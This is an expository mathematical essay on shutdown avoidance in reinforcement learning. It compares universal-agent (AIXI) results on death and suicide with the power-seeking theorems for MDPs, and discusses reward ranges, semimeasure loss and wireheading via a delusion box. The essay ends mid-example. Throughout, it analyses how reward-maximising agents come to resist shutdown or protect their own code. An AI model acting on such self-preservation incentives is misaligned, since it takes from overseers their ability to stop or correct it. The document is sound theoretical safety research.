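# Death in Universal Agents and the Power-Seeking Theorems: Two Formal Accounts of Shutdown Avoidance

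## The question and the two kinds of agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that choose actions to collect a numerical reward. The agent acts, the environment responds with an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Such agents include a program that plays Pac-Man and an abstract mathematical agent that nobody could ever run. Shutdown avoidance is behaviour that prevents people, or events in the agent's surroundings, from ending its activity. The question is whether maximising reward by itself gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, or whether the agent will do so only if its reward has something to do with survival.

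Two papers give mathematical answers. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies universal agents, which are idealised agents that can learn any computable environment. It treats death as the point after which the agent receives nothing more. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies finite environments whose rules the agent already knows. It examines how many of the possible reward functions make it optimal to avoid states that represent shutdown.

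### The informal argument

Both papers make an older claim precise. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show certain "drives" whatever their design. In a talk on the paper, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he gave the example of a chess robot. The robot can play no more chess once someone switches it off, so any action that allows this scores very low by the robot's own standard. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

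Both men qualified the claim. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, conceded that the logic fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, though he thought these irrelevant to most real systems. Bostrom restricted the argument to goals that extend some way into the future. He added that software agents able to copy themselves might have little reason to preserve any particular running copy. Critics objected that the whole argument projects human or animal instincts onto machines. The dispute is hard to settle in words alone, because it depends on how wide the "wide range" of goals is and how rare the exceptions are. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examines the thesis using decision theory, while Martin and colleagues and Turner and colleagues use the theory of reinforcement learning.

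### Reward, policy and value

Time in this theory runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in every situation it could meet. Since an agent that goes on forever could collect an infinite total, theorists usually discount: they multiply the reward r at step t by a weight γ, and choose weights that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total of the discounted rewards,

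V = expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …),

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. To maximise reward, in the sense of the opening question, is to follow an optimal policy.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, offer an example small enough to work out by hand, which they call the "perilous" environment. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 2 is dangerous: each time the agent takes it, there is a chance of one half that the interaction stops there, before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 has the value

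1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 earns twice as much at every step it completes, but the chance that it completes the first t steps is only 1/2 multiplied by itself t times. Its value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Taking the dangerous action once and the safe one from then on yields 3/4, which is less than 1. On the first step alone, the two actions have the same expected reward, since one gives a certain 1 and the other an even chance of 2. The dangerous action is worse only because an early end cuts off later rewards. As with the chess robot, the optimal policy avoids the risk of ending even though nothing in the reward concerns survival.

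The calculation also depends on the convention that steps after termination add nothing to the sum, which is equivalent to giving the terminated agent zero reward for the rest of time. Zero is worse than the rewards of 1 and 2 used here, but it would be better than rewards of −1 and −2. The theorems of Martin and colleagues about death depend on how zero compares with the other possible rewards.

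### A finite environment with known dynamics

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. Their MDPs have finitely many states and actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. An optimal policy is defined for a given transition rule, so the agent has nothing left to learn.

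The power-seeking theorems start from a rewardless MDP, which describes the environment without any reward. The reward function is a separate list with one number for each state, so two visits to the same state earn the same reward, whatever happened in between. A policy only needs to assign an action to each state, and a single discount rate γ between 0 and 1 weights successive rewards by 1, γ, γ² and so on.

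The separation of dynamics from reward carries over to the formula for value. For a given policy and starting state, one can add up the expected visits to each state, discounting later visits more heavily. Turner and colleagues call this list of totals a visit distribution, written **f**. If **r** is the list of rewards, the value of the policy is

V = **f** · **r**,

that is, the discounted visits to each state times the reward of that state, summed over all states. The dynamics and the policy determine **f**; the goal enters only through **r**. One can thus hold fixed the whole set of visit distributions open to the agent, which represents everything it is able to do, and ask which of them comes out best as the rewards change.

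An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues call it a terminal state, meaning that every action leads back to the same state with certainty, and note that the MDP for a task often represents shutdown this way. They distinguish it from a 1-cycle, a state in which the agent can stay forever by choosing the right action. A robot idling in the middle of a room occupies a 1-cycle, because it can either stay or drive off. In their version of Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a terminal state that shows the final position of the game.

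An agent that enters a terminal state makes no further choices but keeps receiving reward. The reward function assigns that state a number R, which the agent collects at every later step, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ) counted from the moment of entry. Rewriting the perilous environment as an MDP requires one state for each of the two rewards and a terminal state, whose reward must also be chosen. If the terminal reward is 0, always taking the dangerous action is worth 2/3, as before. Each unit of terminal reward adds another 2/3, so when that reward exceeds 1/2, the dangerous policy becomes the better one and the agent has reason to seek its end, even though its two actions and the odds of ending are the same.

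### Agents that work from their whole history

A universal agent chooses actions based on its history, the complete sequence of actions it has taken and percepts it has received, rather than on a state drawn from a fixed list. Its policy assigns an action to every possible history. The environment assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the latest action. These probabilities may depend on anything in the past, so no situation need ever recur. Each percept contains the reward, so a description of the environment already includes the rewards. Changing the reward therefore changes the environment, whereas in an MDP one can change the reward and keep the same states and transitions.

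The simplest of these agents is AIμ, named after the true environment μ. From the start, it computes values with the true probabilities and follows the policy with the highest value. It resembles the optimal agent of an MDP, except that its environment may be far more complicated.

AIXI is designed to act in an unknown environment. It considers a vast collection of candidate environments, gives each a weight, and maximises expected reward under the weighted mixture, which Martin and colleagues write as ξ. After every percept it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of candidates that gave the percept a high probability relative to those that gave it a low one. The starting weight of a candidate ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A candidate whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's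 thus starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes AIXI as an extension of Solomonoff induction, a general method for predicting sequences, to an agent that also acts. Martin and colleagues call any agent built this way AIξ, whatever its candidates and weights.

The collection that defines AIXI contains every lower semicomputable environment. An environment is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its probabilities from below, with estimates that never fall and that converge on the true values, though the program may never be able to tell how close it is. Nobody can run AIXI, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no finite computation can even approximate it. They also constructed a nearly optimal version that a computation can approach in the limit. Martin and colleagues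 therefore warn that the computable agents people build may behave differently from AIXI.

### Why AIXI needs semimeasures

The probabilities in an ordinary distribution over the next percept add up to one. AIXI's candidates need not meet that standard. Each is a semimeasure, which requires only that, after every history h and action a,

sum over all percepts e of ν(e | h, a) ≤ 1.

The semimeasure loss at a step is the amount by which the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to less than one. In a simple binary example from Wyeth and Hutter, the first symbol is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so the loss at the first step is 1/2. The probabilities sum to one at every later step.

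AIXI's mixture has to include such defective predictors because of a limit on what algorithms can decide. A program must be able to list and approximate the mixture, and each candidate in it corresponds to a probabilistic program that produces percepts. Some of these programs produce percepts forever. Another might produce a hundred and then start a calculation that never finishes, and an outside observer cannot be sure whether it is stuck or merely slow. This is an instance of the halting problem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. It follows, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, that no algorithm can pick out the programs that compute proper probability measures. A mixture that includes all of those programs must therefore include the defective ones too.

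Solomonoff proposed a well-defined procedure that scales up the mixture's probabilities at each step until they add to one. But Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, let alone one that keeps the mixture lower semicomputable.

The loss therefore stays in AIXI's predictions, and the mathematics allows more than one interpretation of it. Martin and colleagues read it as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die at the next step, because an agent that receives no percept has no complete history to act on. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next.

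Martin and colleagues also define death much like the terminal state of an MDP. Because a universal agent has no states, they use percepts instead. The agent is in a death state if the same percept recurs with probability one at every step from then on, whatever the agent does. That percept includes a reward, whose size must be specified.

### What each set of theorems holds fixed

The results differ in their logical form as well as in their agents. Martin and colleagues fix the range of the rewards and prove what one agent does. For instance, if no reward is negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain and immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero. This holds in every environment that meets these conditions, whether the rewards come from playing chess or from counting grains of sand.

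Turner and colleagues fix the dynamics of the environment and vary the reward function. Their theorems compare two options, one of which keeps more possibilities open. Among the reward functions obtained by shuffling the same rewards among the states, at least as many strictly favour that option as strictly favour the other. The theorems therefore allow exceptions, such as a reward function that assigns a reward of 1 to the terminal state and 0 to every other state, which makes it optimal to enter the terminal state as soon as possible. This is Omohundro's perverse goal written as an MDP, and it belongs to the minority. The theorems also give every reward function in the shuffled set the same weight, whereas Turner and colleagues point out that designers may be more likely to specify some than others, so the count does not estimate how likely an actual agent is to have a particular goal.

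## Death as a missing percept and as a state with zero reward

Martin and colleagues define death both as the absence of a percept and as a percept that repeats forever. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves identically under either definition if the repeated percept has a reward of zero. Their results about which agents avoid death and which seek it follow from this zero reward.

### Two definitions of death

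L(h, a) is the semimeasure loss of the true environment μ after history h and action a. Under the definition that Martin and colleagues call semimeasure-death, this is the probability that no percept arrives and the agent dies. In the perilous environment, L is 0 after the safe action and 1/2 after the dangerous one. For any sequence of death probabilities, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses.

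Under the other definition, the interaction continues, but the agent is in a death state, where it receives the same death percept forever. It dies at step t if it enters the death state at that step. The percept's observation is irrelevant, because nothing the agent does in response has any effect. The reward matters a great deal, since the agent compares it with what it could earn by staying alive.

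An environment can have both a death state and semimeasure loss, which seem to be two different ways for the agent to die. Martin and colleagues remove this duplication by converting the loss into a death state.

### Value when the interaction may stop

The conversion requires a formula for value that still works when the probabilities sum to less than one. At step t, after history h, the value of a policy is

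V(h) = (1/Γₜ) × (sum over k = t, t+1, t+2, … of γₖ × Rₖ),

where Rₖ is the sum of all possible rewards at step k, each multiplied by the probability that the interaction gets that far and yields it. A step that never happens adds nothing.

Leike and Hutter define the divisor Γₜ as the total discount weight from step t onward, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …. Martin and colleagues instead print the sum of the weights from step 1 up to step t, which appears to be a slip. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. Its value at step 1 should be the average reward, 1, and dividing by the total weight gives this. The printed sum contains only the first weight at that step, so dividing by it gives 2, which is larger than any reward the agent can receive. The slip doesn't affect the theorems, because an agent choosing between actions at one history divides all their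 values by the same positive number.

How the formula treats rewards received before death makes a bigger difference. An older definition of AIXI's value, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, adds up the rewards of the first m steps, multiplies the total by the probability of that whole history, and lets m grow without limit. If the interaction ends, all earlier rewards drop out of the sum. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent with two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Action β gives a tiny reward ε, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the iterative definition, α has a value of zero, so the agent chooses β even though its reward is smaller.

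Leike and Hutter avoid this with a recursive definition that counts every reward the agent receives. It is equivalent to the formula above, and Martin and colleagues use it too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same discrepancy using the death reading. If an agent dies after two steps, one definition leaves out the rewards from those two steps. The definitions differ only for semimeasures, because with proper probabilities the interaction never stops.

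### The equivalent death-state environment

To convert an environment μ into a new environment μ′, take the list of possible percepts and add a death percept d that is not already on it. Give d a reward of zero. As long as d has not occurred, keep the probability of every ordinary percept exactly as it was in μ, and assign d the probability that μ left unassigned:

μ′(d | h, a) = L(h, a).

Once d has occurred, give it probability one at every later step.

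The probabilities in μ′ now sum to one. Before death, the ordinary percepts have total probability 1 − L(h, a) and d has probability L(h, a). After death, d has probability 1. In the perilous environment, the dangerous action leads to a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and to a death percept that recurs forever with probability 1/2.

Theorem 5 states that every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ, starting from any history in which d has not occurred. To prove it, fix a later step k and consider all the sequences of percepts that the agent could receive from now until then. Some of them end in an ordinary percept. None of these can contain d at an earlier position, because d never gives way to anything else, so each has the same probability in μ′ as in μ and contributes the same amount to the value. The remaining sequences end in d. Each contributes

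γₖ × 0 × (its probability) = 0.

The expected reward at every step k is therefore the same in both environments, so the discounted sums are equal too.

Every policy has the same value in both environments, so the policies rank the same and an optimal agent acts the same way in both. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent with a semimeasure as its model behaves as if death had a reward of zero, although that number appears nowhere in the model. The agent can plan around death without any explicit representation of it for its designers to recognise.

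They also argue that the agreement between two such different definitions should increase confidence that they capture something general about death. The agreement depends on the choice of reward, however. A short calculation shows what happens if the death percept carries some other reward R. Let D be the expected share of the total discount weight that falls on steps at which the agent is dead. Then

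V′ = V + R × D.

In the perilous environment, D is 2/3 for an agent that always takes the dangerous action and 0 for one that always takes the safe action. Any R other than zero therefore changes the value of the dangerous policy but not the safe one. The two definitions of death agree because Martin and colleagues set the reward to zero, which the formula for value already implied.

### When the agent avoids death and when it seeks it

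If an action is certain to end the interaction, every percept after it has probability zero, so every term in the action's value is zero and the action has value 0. This is Lemma 6 of the paper. The two main theorems about AIμ, the agent that knows the true environment, compare this 0 with the values of other actions.

Theorem 7 states that if rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. The proof also assumes that at every history, at least one action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative. The deadly action has a value of 0, so it is not the best one available.

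The side assumption excludes agents that can gain no further reward. For example, a robot might receive a reward for delivering a parcel and zero reward forever afterwards. Once it has made the delivery, living and dying are both worth zero, and an optimal policy may choose either. Martin and colleagues set such cases aside because the agent has no interesting decision to make. Even so, a reward-maximiser with non-negative rewards has no reason to resist being switched off in these cases.

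Theorem 8 covers the opposite case, in which all rewards are bounded and negative. AIμ then takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever it has one. The deadly action again has a value of 0. Every other action has a value below 0 because it has some chance of producing a percept, and every percept carries a negative reward.

Theorem 8 requires strictly negative rewards, but elsewhere in the paper Martin and colleagues describe the death-seeking agent as one with rewards between −1 and 0, a range that includes zero. If rewards can be zero, an action that leads to an endless life of zero reward ties with death. The side assumption does not rule out this tie, because it requires only that some action, perhaps a third one, have a nonzero value. For this wider range, the proof shows that nothing is better than certain death, but not that the agent must choose it.

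### The price of survival

Both theorems deal with death that is certain and immediate, and an agent with non-negative rewards may accept death that is delayed or uncertain. In the example from Leike and Hutter, AIμ with the recursive value takes action α, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to certain death one step later. Theorem 7 does not forbid this because there is no loss at the first step, where α produces a percept, and no action can produce one at the second.

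The agent may also accept a risk of immediate death if the reward is large enough. In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, the safe policy has value 1 and the dangerous policy has value 2/3. To extend their example, suppose that the dangerous action gives a reward of k instead of 2. If the odds and discount weights stay the same, the value of the dangerous policy grows in proportion to the reward and becomes k/3, which exceeds 1 when k exceeds 3. At k = 4, an optimal agent takes an even chance of death at every step, although it has a safe alternative and no reward is negative. Its chance of surviving ten steps is less than one in a thousand.

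The threshold depends on how much the agent cares about the future. With the usual geometric discounting at a rate γ, the dangerous policy becomes better when

k > 1 + 1/(1 − γ).

The weights in the original example correspond to γ = 1/2 and give the threshold of 3. The threshold rises to 11 at γ = 0.9 and to 101 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a longer horizon loses more by dying, so it needs a larger reward to take the same risk, but for any fixed γ below 1 some finite reward is enough.

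An agent with negative rewards may still choose to live if dying carries a large enough penalty. Suppose rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent can either live forever with a reward of −0.4 at each step or take an action that gives a reward of −1 once and then ends the interaction. Living has a value of −0.4 and ending the interaction has a value of −0.5, so the agent stays alive. Theorem 8 applies only when the agent can die without first receiving another negative reward.

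### Why adding a constant changes the choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same number to every reward makes no difference to the optimal policy. Leike and Hutter attach a condition to this rule: the environment must be a proper probability measure. An agent that is certain to receive a reward at every step gains the same amount from the addition whatever it does. An agent that may die collects the addition only while it is alive. If c is the number added, the value of a policy changes from V to

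V + c × (1 − D),

where D is again the share of discount weight that falls after death. Raising all rewards therefore favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, and lowering them favours policies that end sooner. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no such effect, since the implicit reward of death is zero and stays zero.

In the perilous environment, the safe policy becomes worth 1 + c and the dangerous one 2/3 + c/3. These values are equal at c = −1/2, when the two rewards are 1/2 and 3/2. Below that point the dangerous policy is better, so the agent's preference reverses while both rewards are still positive, well before Theorem 8 applies.

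Martin and colleagues attribute the effect to the use of a semimeasure, and describe the reward range as a parameter that sets a universal agent's drive for self-preservation. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. Yet their own conversion shows that this reversal does not require missing probability. The environment μ′ is a proper measure, and the same reversal occurs there if the living agent's rewards are shifted while the death reward stays at zero. If the death reward is shifted too, every policy gains exactly c and the choice stays the same. The reversal therefore comes from leaving death out of the shift. This omission is easy to make with a semimeasure, because it contains no death percept whose reward a designer could adjust.

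An earlier result about mortality depends on a similar zero. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents modelled on AIXI that can change their own code, in environments that can read the code but not alter it. It introduces a "Simpleton Gambit" to examine whether such agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. A companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau), also lets the environment rewrite the code. Death in this setting is damage to the program that chooses the actions, and observations and rewards may continue afterward.

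Ring and Orseau gave their agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own inputs before receiving them. A reward-maximising agent uses it to set its reward permanently to 1, the maximum. It then has nothing to gain from the outside world except protection from changes to its code. Ring and Orseau compared this agent with a "survival agent", which receives a utility of 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise. In one special case, the only possible alternative to the original code is a simpleton program that always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0. An optimal reward-maximiser that knows its environment then receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves just like the survival agent.

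They presented this as an argument from a special case rather than a general theorem, though they thought it had wider significance. The argument also relies on the simpleton's reward being lower than the maximum. If rewards ranged from −1 to 0 and the simpleton still received 0, the intact agent could at best match it and would have no reason to protect its code.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a "tripwire". An agent whose rewards made death attractive would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. Its designers would not need to specify or enforce a forbidden condition. However, Martin and colleagues caution that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

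### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether a missing percept should be interpreted as death. Under that interpretation, a semimeasure describes a world in which some histories end, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. Anyone who adopts this interpretation has to assign a value to each finite history. The simplest choice, used in the recursive value, is the sum of the discounted rewards received before the history ends, but other choices are possible.

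Their alternative is to treat the loss as ignorance about what comes next. The history continues, but the model fails to predict how. A semimeasure ν then stands for a whole family of probability distributions, which they call a credal set. It contains every probability measure p that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does:

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

Informally, each member of the family distributes the missing probability over the possible continuations. If the missing probability is 1/2, a member might assign all of it to a continuation with high rewards, all of it to one with low rewards, or some to each.

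To choose an action, the agent needs a single number from this family. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the expected value to probabilities that do not add up. Let f be the discounted total of the rewards along an infinite history. Its Choquet integral is

(integral over b from 0 to ∞ of ν(f ≥ b)) + (integral over b from −∞ to 0 of [ν(f ≥ b) − 1]).

For a proper probability measure, this equals the ordinary expected value. For the semimeasures here, it equals the lowest expected value under any measure in the credal set. The agent thus evaluates each policy as if all the missing probability went to the worst possible continuation.

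If the possible rewards are non-negative and include zero, every further reward is zero in the worst continuation. The Choquet integral then equals the recursive value, and the agent makes the same choices as an agent that believes it may die. The two readings give different results when the rewards are negative.

Suppose the possible rewards are −1, −1/2 and 0, and the discount weights sum to one. The agent can choose "work", which yields −1/2 at every step, or "stop", after which no percept arrives. On the death reading, stopping is worth 0 and working −1/2, so the agent stops. On the ignorance reading, ν gives no information about what follows "stop". For any b above −1, the event that the total reaches at least b has ν-probability zero, because some continuations fall short of it. For b at or below −1 the probability is one, since no continuation can do worse. The first integral is then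 zero and the second is

integral over b from −1 to 0 of (0 − 1) = −1.

Stopping is now worth −1, the value of the lowest reward forever, and the agent prefers to work.

Adding 1 to every reward turns the possible rewards into 0, 1/2 and 1. Working is then worth 1/2 and stopping 0 on both readings, so the death-reading agent switches from stopping to working. The agent that treats the loss as ignorance still prefers working, by the same margin of 1/2. Adding a constant c to all rewards never changes this second agent's ranking of policies, because every member of the credal set is a proper probability measure. Each expected value therefore rises by exactly c, and so does the lowest one.

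Under this rule, an action that is certain to end the interaction at once can never be better than the alternatives, whatever the reward range, because its value is that of the worst possible future. An action that only risks ending the interaction can be better, as the perilous environment shows. Wyeth and Hutter note that its reward set contains only 1 and 2, so the Choquet value of the dangerous policy is higher than 2/3. The exact value is 4/3, because the worst continuation after a missing percept gives a reward of 1 at every step, the same as the safe action, and this adds 2/3 to the original value. An agent with the supposedly pessimistic rule therefore takes the dangerous action every time. If zero is added to the list of possible rewards, even though this environment never produces it, the value returns to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe action. Under the ignorance reading, the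 agent's choice no longer depends on shifting the rewards, but it does depend on which rewards count as possible.

Another option is Solomonoff's normalisation, which removes the danger from the perilous environment, so the dangerous action yields more reward. The table gives the calculated values of always taking the safe action and always taking the dangerous one. Each row lists the only two possible rewards.

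| Rewards (safe, dangerous) | Loss as death with reward zero | Loss as ignorance, worst continuation | Probabilities scaled up to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2/3 | 1, 4/3 | 1, 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| −2, −1 | −2, −1/3 | −2, −5/3 | −2, −1 |

Only the death reading changes its preferred action when the rewards shift.

Wyeth and Hutter also see a technical advantage in the Choquet integral. If utilities are non-negative and meet some mild conditions, a program can approximate the resulting value from below, just as it can approximate AIXI's mixture. When some rewards are negative, the value on the death reading generally cannot be approximated this way. They add that this advantage does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's earlier nearly optimal, limit-computable version of AIXI, because that result requires only a weaker kind of computability.

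The choice between the readings matters more for AIXI than for AIμ. In Theorems 7 and 8 the environment is known, so one can stipulate that it sometimes stops sending percepts. AIXI's mixture, however, loses probability because of programs that may get stuck for reasons unrelated to any danger to the agent, which supports Wyeth and Hutter's doubt about the death reading. They also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, as their own proposal does. An optimistic agent could use the same credal set and assume the best possible continuation, and then stopping would never be worse than any alternative. They suggest that a philosophically justified way of normalising the probabilities might be better than either reading.

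## What a universal agent comes to believe about its survival

AIμ knows the chance of death at every step, so surviving teaches it nothing. AIXI has to estimate that chance from experience. Its estimate is the semimeasure loss of its mixture ξ, which works out as a weighted average over the candidate environments ν:

L_ξ(h, a) = sum over ν of (current weight of ν) × L_ν(h, a).

The estimate changes as AIXI shifts weight between more and less deadly candidate environments. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if the probability of death is zero after every history and action, and risky otherwise. They assume throughout that the true environment is among the candidates.

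### Learning that a safe environment is safe

If the true environment μ is safe and computable, AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero with probability one, whatever actions it takes (Theorem 9).

The proof uses the fact that ξ, a Bayesian mixture, includes μ with some starting weight w and so gives every history at least w times the probability that μ gives it. If ξ kept underestimating what happens by a noticeable margin, the shortfalls would multiply from step to step and eventually push the history's probability below this limit. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, proved that a suitable measure of the prediction error, added up over all time, has an expected total of at most ln(1/w). Because this total is finite, the errors shrink to zero. The probabilities in μ add up to one, so the sum of those in ξ approaches one and the loss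 disappears.

Hutter's proof also limits the estimated danger itself. One of his inequalities contains a term equal to the semimeasure loss, which he drops because he doesn't need it. Keeping it gives, for a safe environment,

expected value of (L_ξ at step 1 + L_ξ at step 2 + …) ≤ ln(1/w).

For AIXI, the right-hand side is K(μ) × ln 2. If the shortest program for the environment is 100 bits long, the limit is about 69, so the estimate exceeds 1% on at most about 6,900 steps on average.

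Suppose an agent considers only two environments, which produce the same percepts. In one it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and in the other it cannot die. It considers them equally likely, so its first estimate of the risk is 5%, and the estimate falls with each step it survives. If it is in the safe environment, its estimates over an endless life add up to about 0.68, just under the limit of ln 2, or about 0.69.

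### Survival as evidence

While the same agent is alive in the dangerous world, it receives the percepts it would have received in the safe world, so its beliefs change in the same way.

Theorem 10 generalises this example. It compares a risky environment μ with its normalised version μ_norm. Solomonoff's scaling procedure produces μ_norm by removing the possibility of death while keeping the relative chances of the percepts the same. Martin and colleagues assume that μ_norm is also among the candidates, which they consider a mild assumption for AIXI. They prove that the ratio of the agent's belief in μ to its belief in μ_norm never rises.

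The proof applies Bayes' rule. The probability of any percept the agent receives is 1 − L times as large under μ as under μ_norm, where L is the true chance of death at that step. Each survived step therefore multiplies the odds on μ by 1 − L. In the example, the odds on danger after n steps are 0.9 to the power n.

| Steps survived | Odds on danger | Probability of danger | Estimated chance of death at the next step |
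|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

In the dangerous world, the true chance of death at the next step is 10% in every row.

Martin and colleagues attribute the result to an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for observing restrict what the observer can see. Only the agent's own death could favour μ over μ_norm, and the agent cannot learn from that. Watching other agents die would not help it distinguish the two, because μ_norm predicts those deaths in the same proportions and leaves out only the agent's own.

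"Death in Universal Agents" calls this counterintuitive, but the agent has reasoned correctly. If a thousand such agents start in safe worlds and a thousand in dangerous ones, then after ten steps all of the first group and about 349 of the second are still alive. About 26% of the survivors are in danger, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being in danger. That probability is correct on average across the two kinds of world, but too low for every survivor in a dangerous one.

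Few agents in the dangerous world survive long enough to become confident that it is safe. Since the example starts from even odds, the second column of the table also gives the chance of surviving that long in the dangerous world. Only about one agent in two hundred survives the 50 steps needed to reach the belief in the last row. If the safe candidate's shortest program were ten bits longer, the odds would start at about a thousand to one in favour of danger. The agent would then need 66 steps to reach even odds, and its chance of surviving them is just under one in a thousand. In general, the chance that an agent in μ ever survives long enough for the odds to shift towards safety by a factor of k is at most 1/k.

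Theorem 10 concerns only the ratio of two beliefs. Both may lose weight to a third candidate, so the theorem alone does not determine what the agent will finally believe.

### When the danger is real

Theorem 11 covers the whole mixture. If μ is computable and risky, AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero along the sequence of actions it takes, again with μ-probability one. The proof treats μ_norm as the true environment. Histories are at least as probable under μ_norm as under μ, so a bound on the total error in predicting μ_norm still holds when averaged over histories drawn from μ. The mixture's predictions therefore converge to those of μ_norm, which gives death zero probability.

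The meaning of "probability one" has to be specified here, because some histories in μ end. In ordinary probability theory, as Hutter defines it, a quantity converges with probability one if the infinite sequences on which it converges have total probability one. Wyeth and Hutter derive a distribution over finite and infinite histories that extends this definition to a semimeasure. Under that distribution, a life in the example that ends after exactly n percepts has probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. These probabilities add up to one, so the infinite lives have total probability zero.

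The theorem can thus mean that endless lives on which the estimate fails to vanish have a total probability of zero, but it cannot mean that the agent has a 100% chance of living forever and having its estimate vanish. The first reading holds in the example only because all endless lives together have probability zero. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2013) describes the same possibility in general terms. It trims a semimeasure to a measure on infinite sequences by discarding whatever probability is lost later on, and it includes a semimeasure for which the resulting measure is zero everywhere.

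An agent has a positive probability of surviving forever if the danger fades quickly enough. Suppose the chance of death is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The chance of surviving every step is then 1/2. If the agent starts with even odds between this world and its safe version, its odds on the dangerous world fall towards 1/2 as it survives, so the probability it gives that world falls towards 1/3. Its estimate of the chance of death at each step is always too low and approaches one third of the true chance, though both tend to zero.

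If the risks of death along a history add up to infinity, the agent is certain to die at some point. So on almost every history in which the agent lives forever, the true chance of death on the path taken also tends to zero. Martin and colleagues write that the agent's estimate vanishes regardless of the true death probability, but an agent that lives forever almost never faces a lasting danger that this estimate would miss.

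In the 10% example, where the danger is constant, μ_norm gives exactly the distribution of histories among agents still alive after any finite number of steps. By Theorem 9, applied to μ_norm, nearly all survivors at a late enough step estimate their risk of dying as close to zero, even though a tenth of them are about to die.

### What the results require of the prior

Martin and colleagues state that all their theorems except Theorem 11 apply to AIξ, the agent with an arbitrary mixture. They restrict Theorem 11 to AIXI because its proof uses the Solomonoff prior, AIXI's weighting by program length. Under that prior, the total squared error is at most K(μ_norm) × ln 2, which is finite.

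The restriction seems unnecessary. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* bounds the same squared differences for a general mixture, with ln(1/w) in place of the complexity term. If w is the prior weight of μ_norm, the bound is finite whenever w is positive, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Theorem 11 then holds for any mixture that includes μ_norm. The Solomonoff prior guarantees that μ_norm is included when μ is computable, and it expresses the bound in terms of program length.

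Leaving out μ_norm changes the result. Suppose the only candidates are the environment with a 10% risk and another with a 5% risk. Each survived step multiplies the odds on the 10% environment by 0.9/0.95, so the estimated risk falls to 5% and stays there. Theorem 10 requires both μ and μ_norm to be among the candidates but doesn't require particular weights, and Theorem 9 requires only the true environment to be among them.

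Wyeth and Hutter favour the alternative reading, in which semimeasure loss is a defect in the predictor. The same mathematics is less surprising on this reading. Candidates that stop producing predictions lose weight whenever another percept arrives, and those that keep predicting come to dominate. The agent learns that its percepts continue, without having held any view about death.

### The cliff

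The convergence in Theorem 11 applies only to the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has two actions. One is always safe and yields the same percept each time. The other is to jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill the agent.

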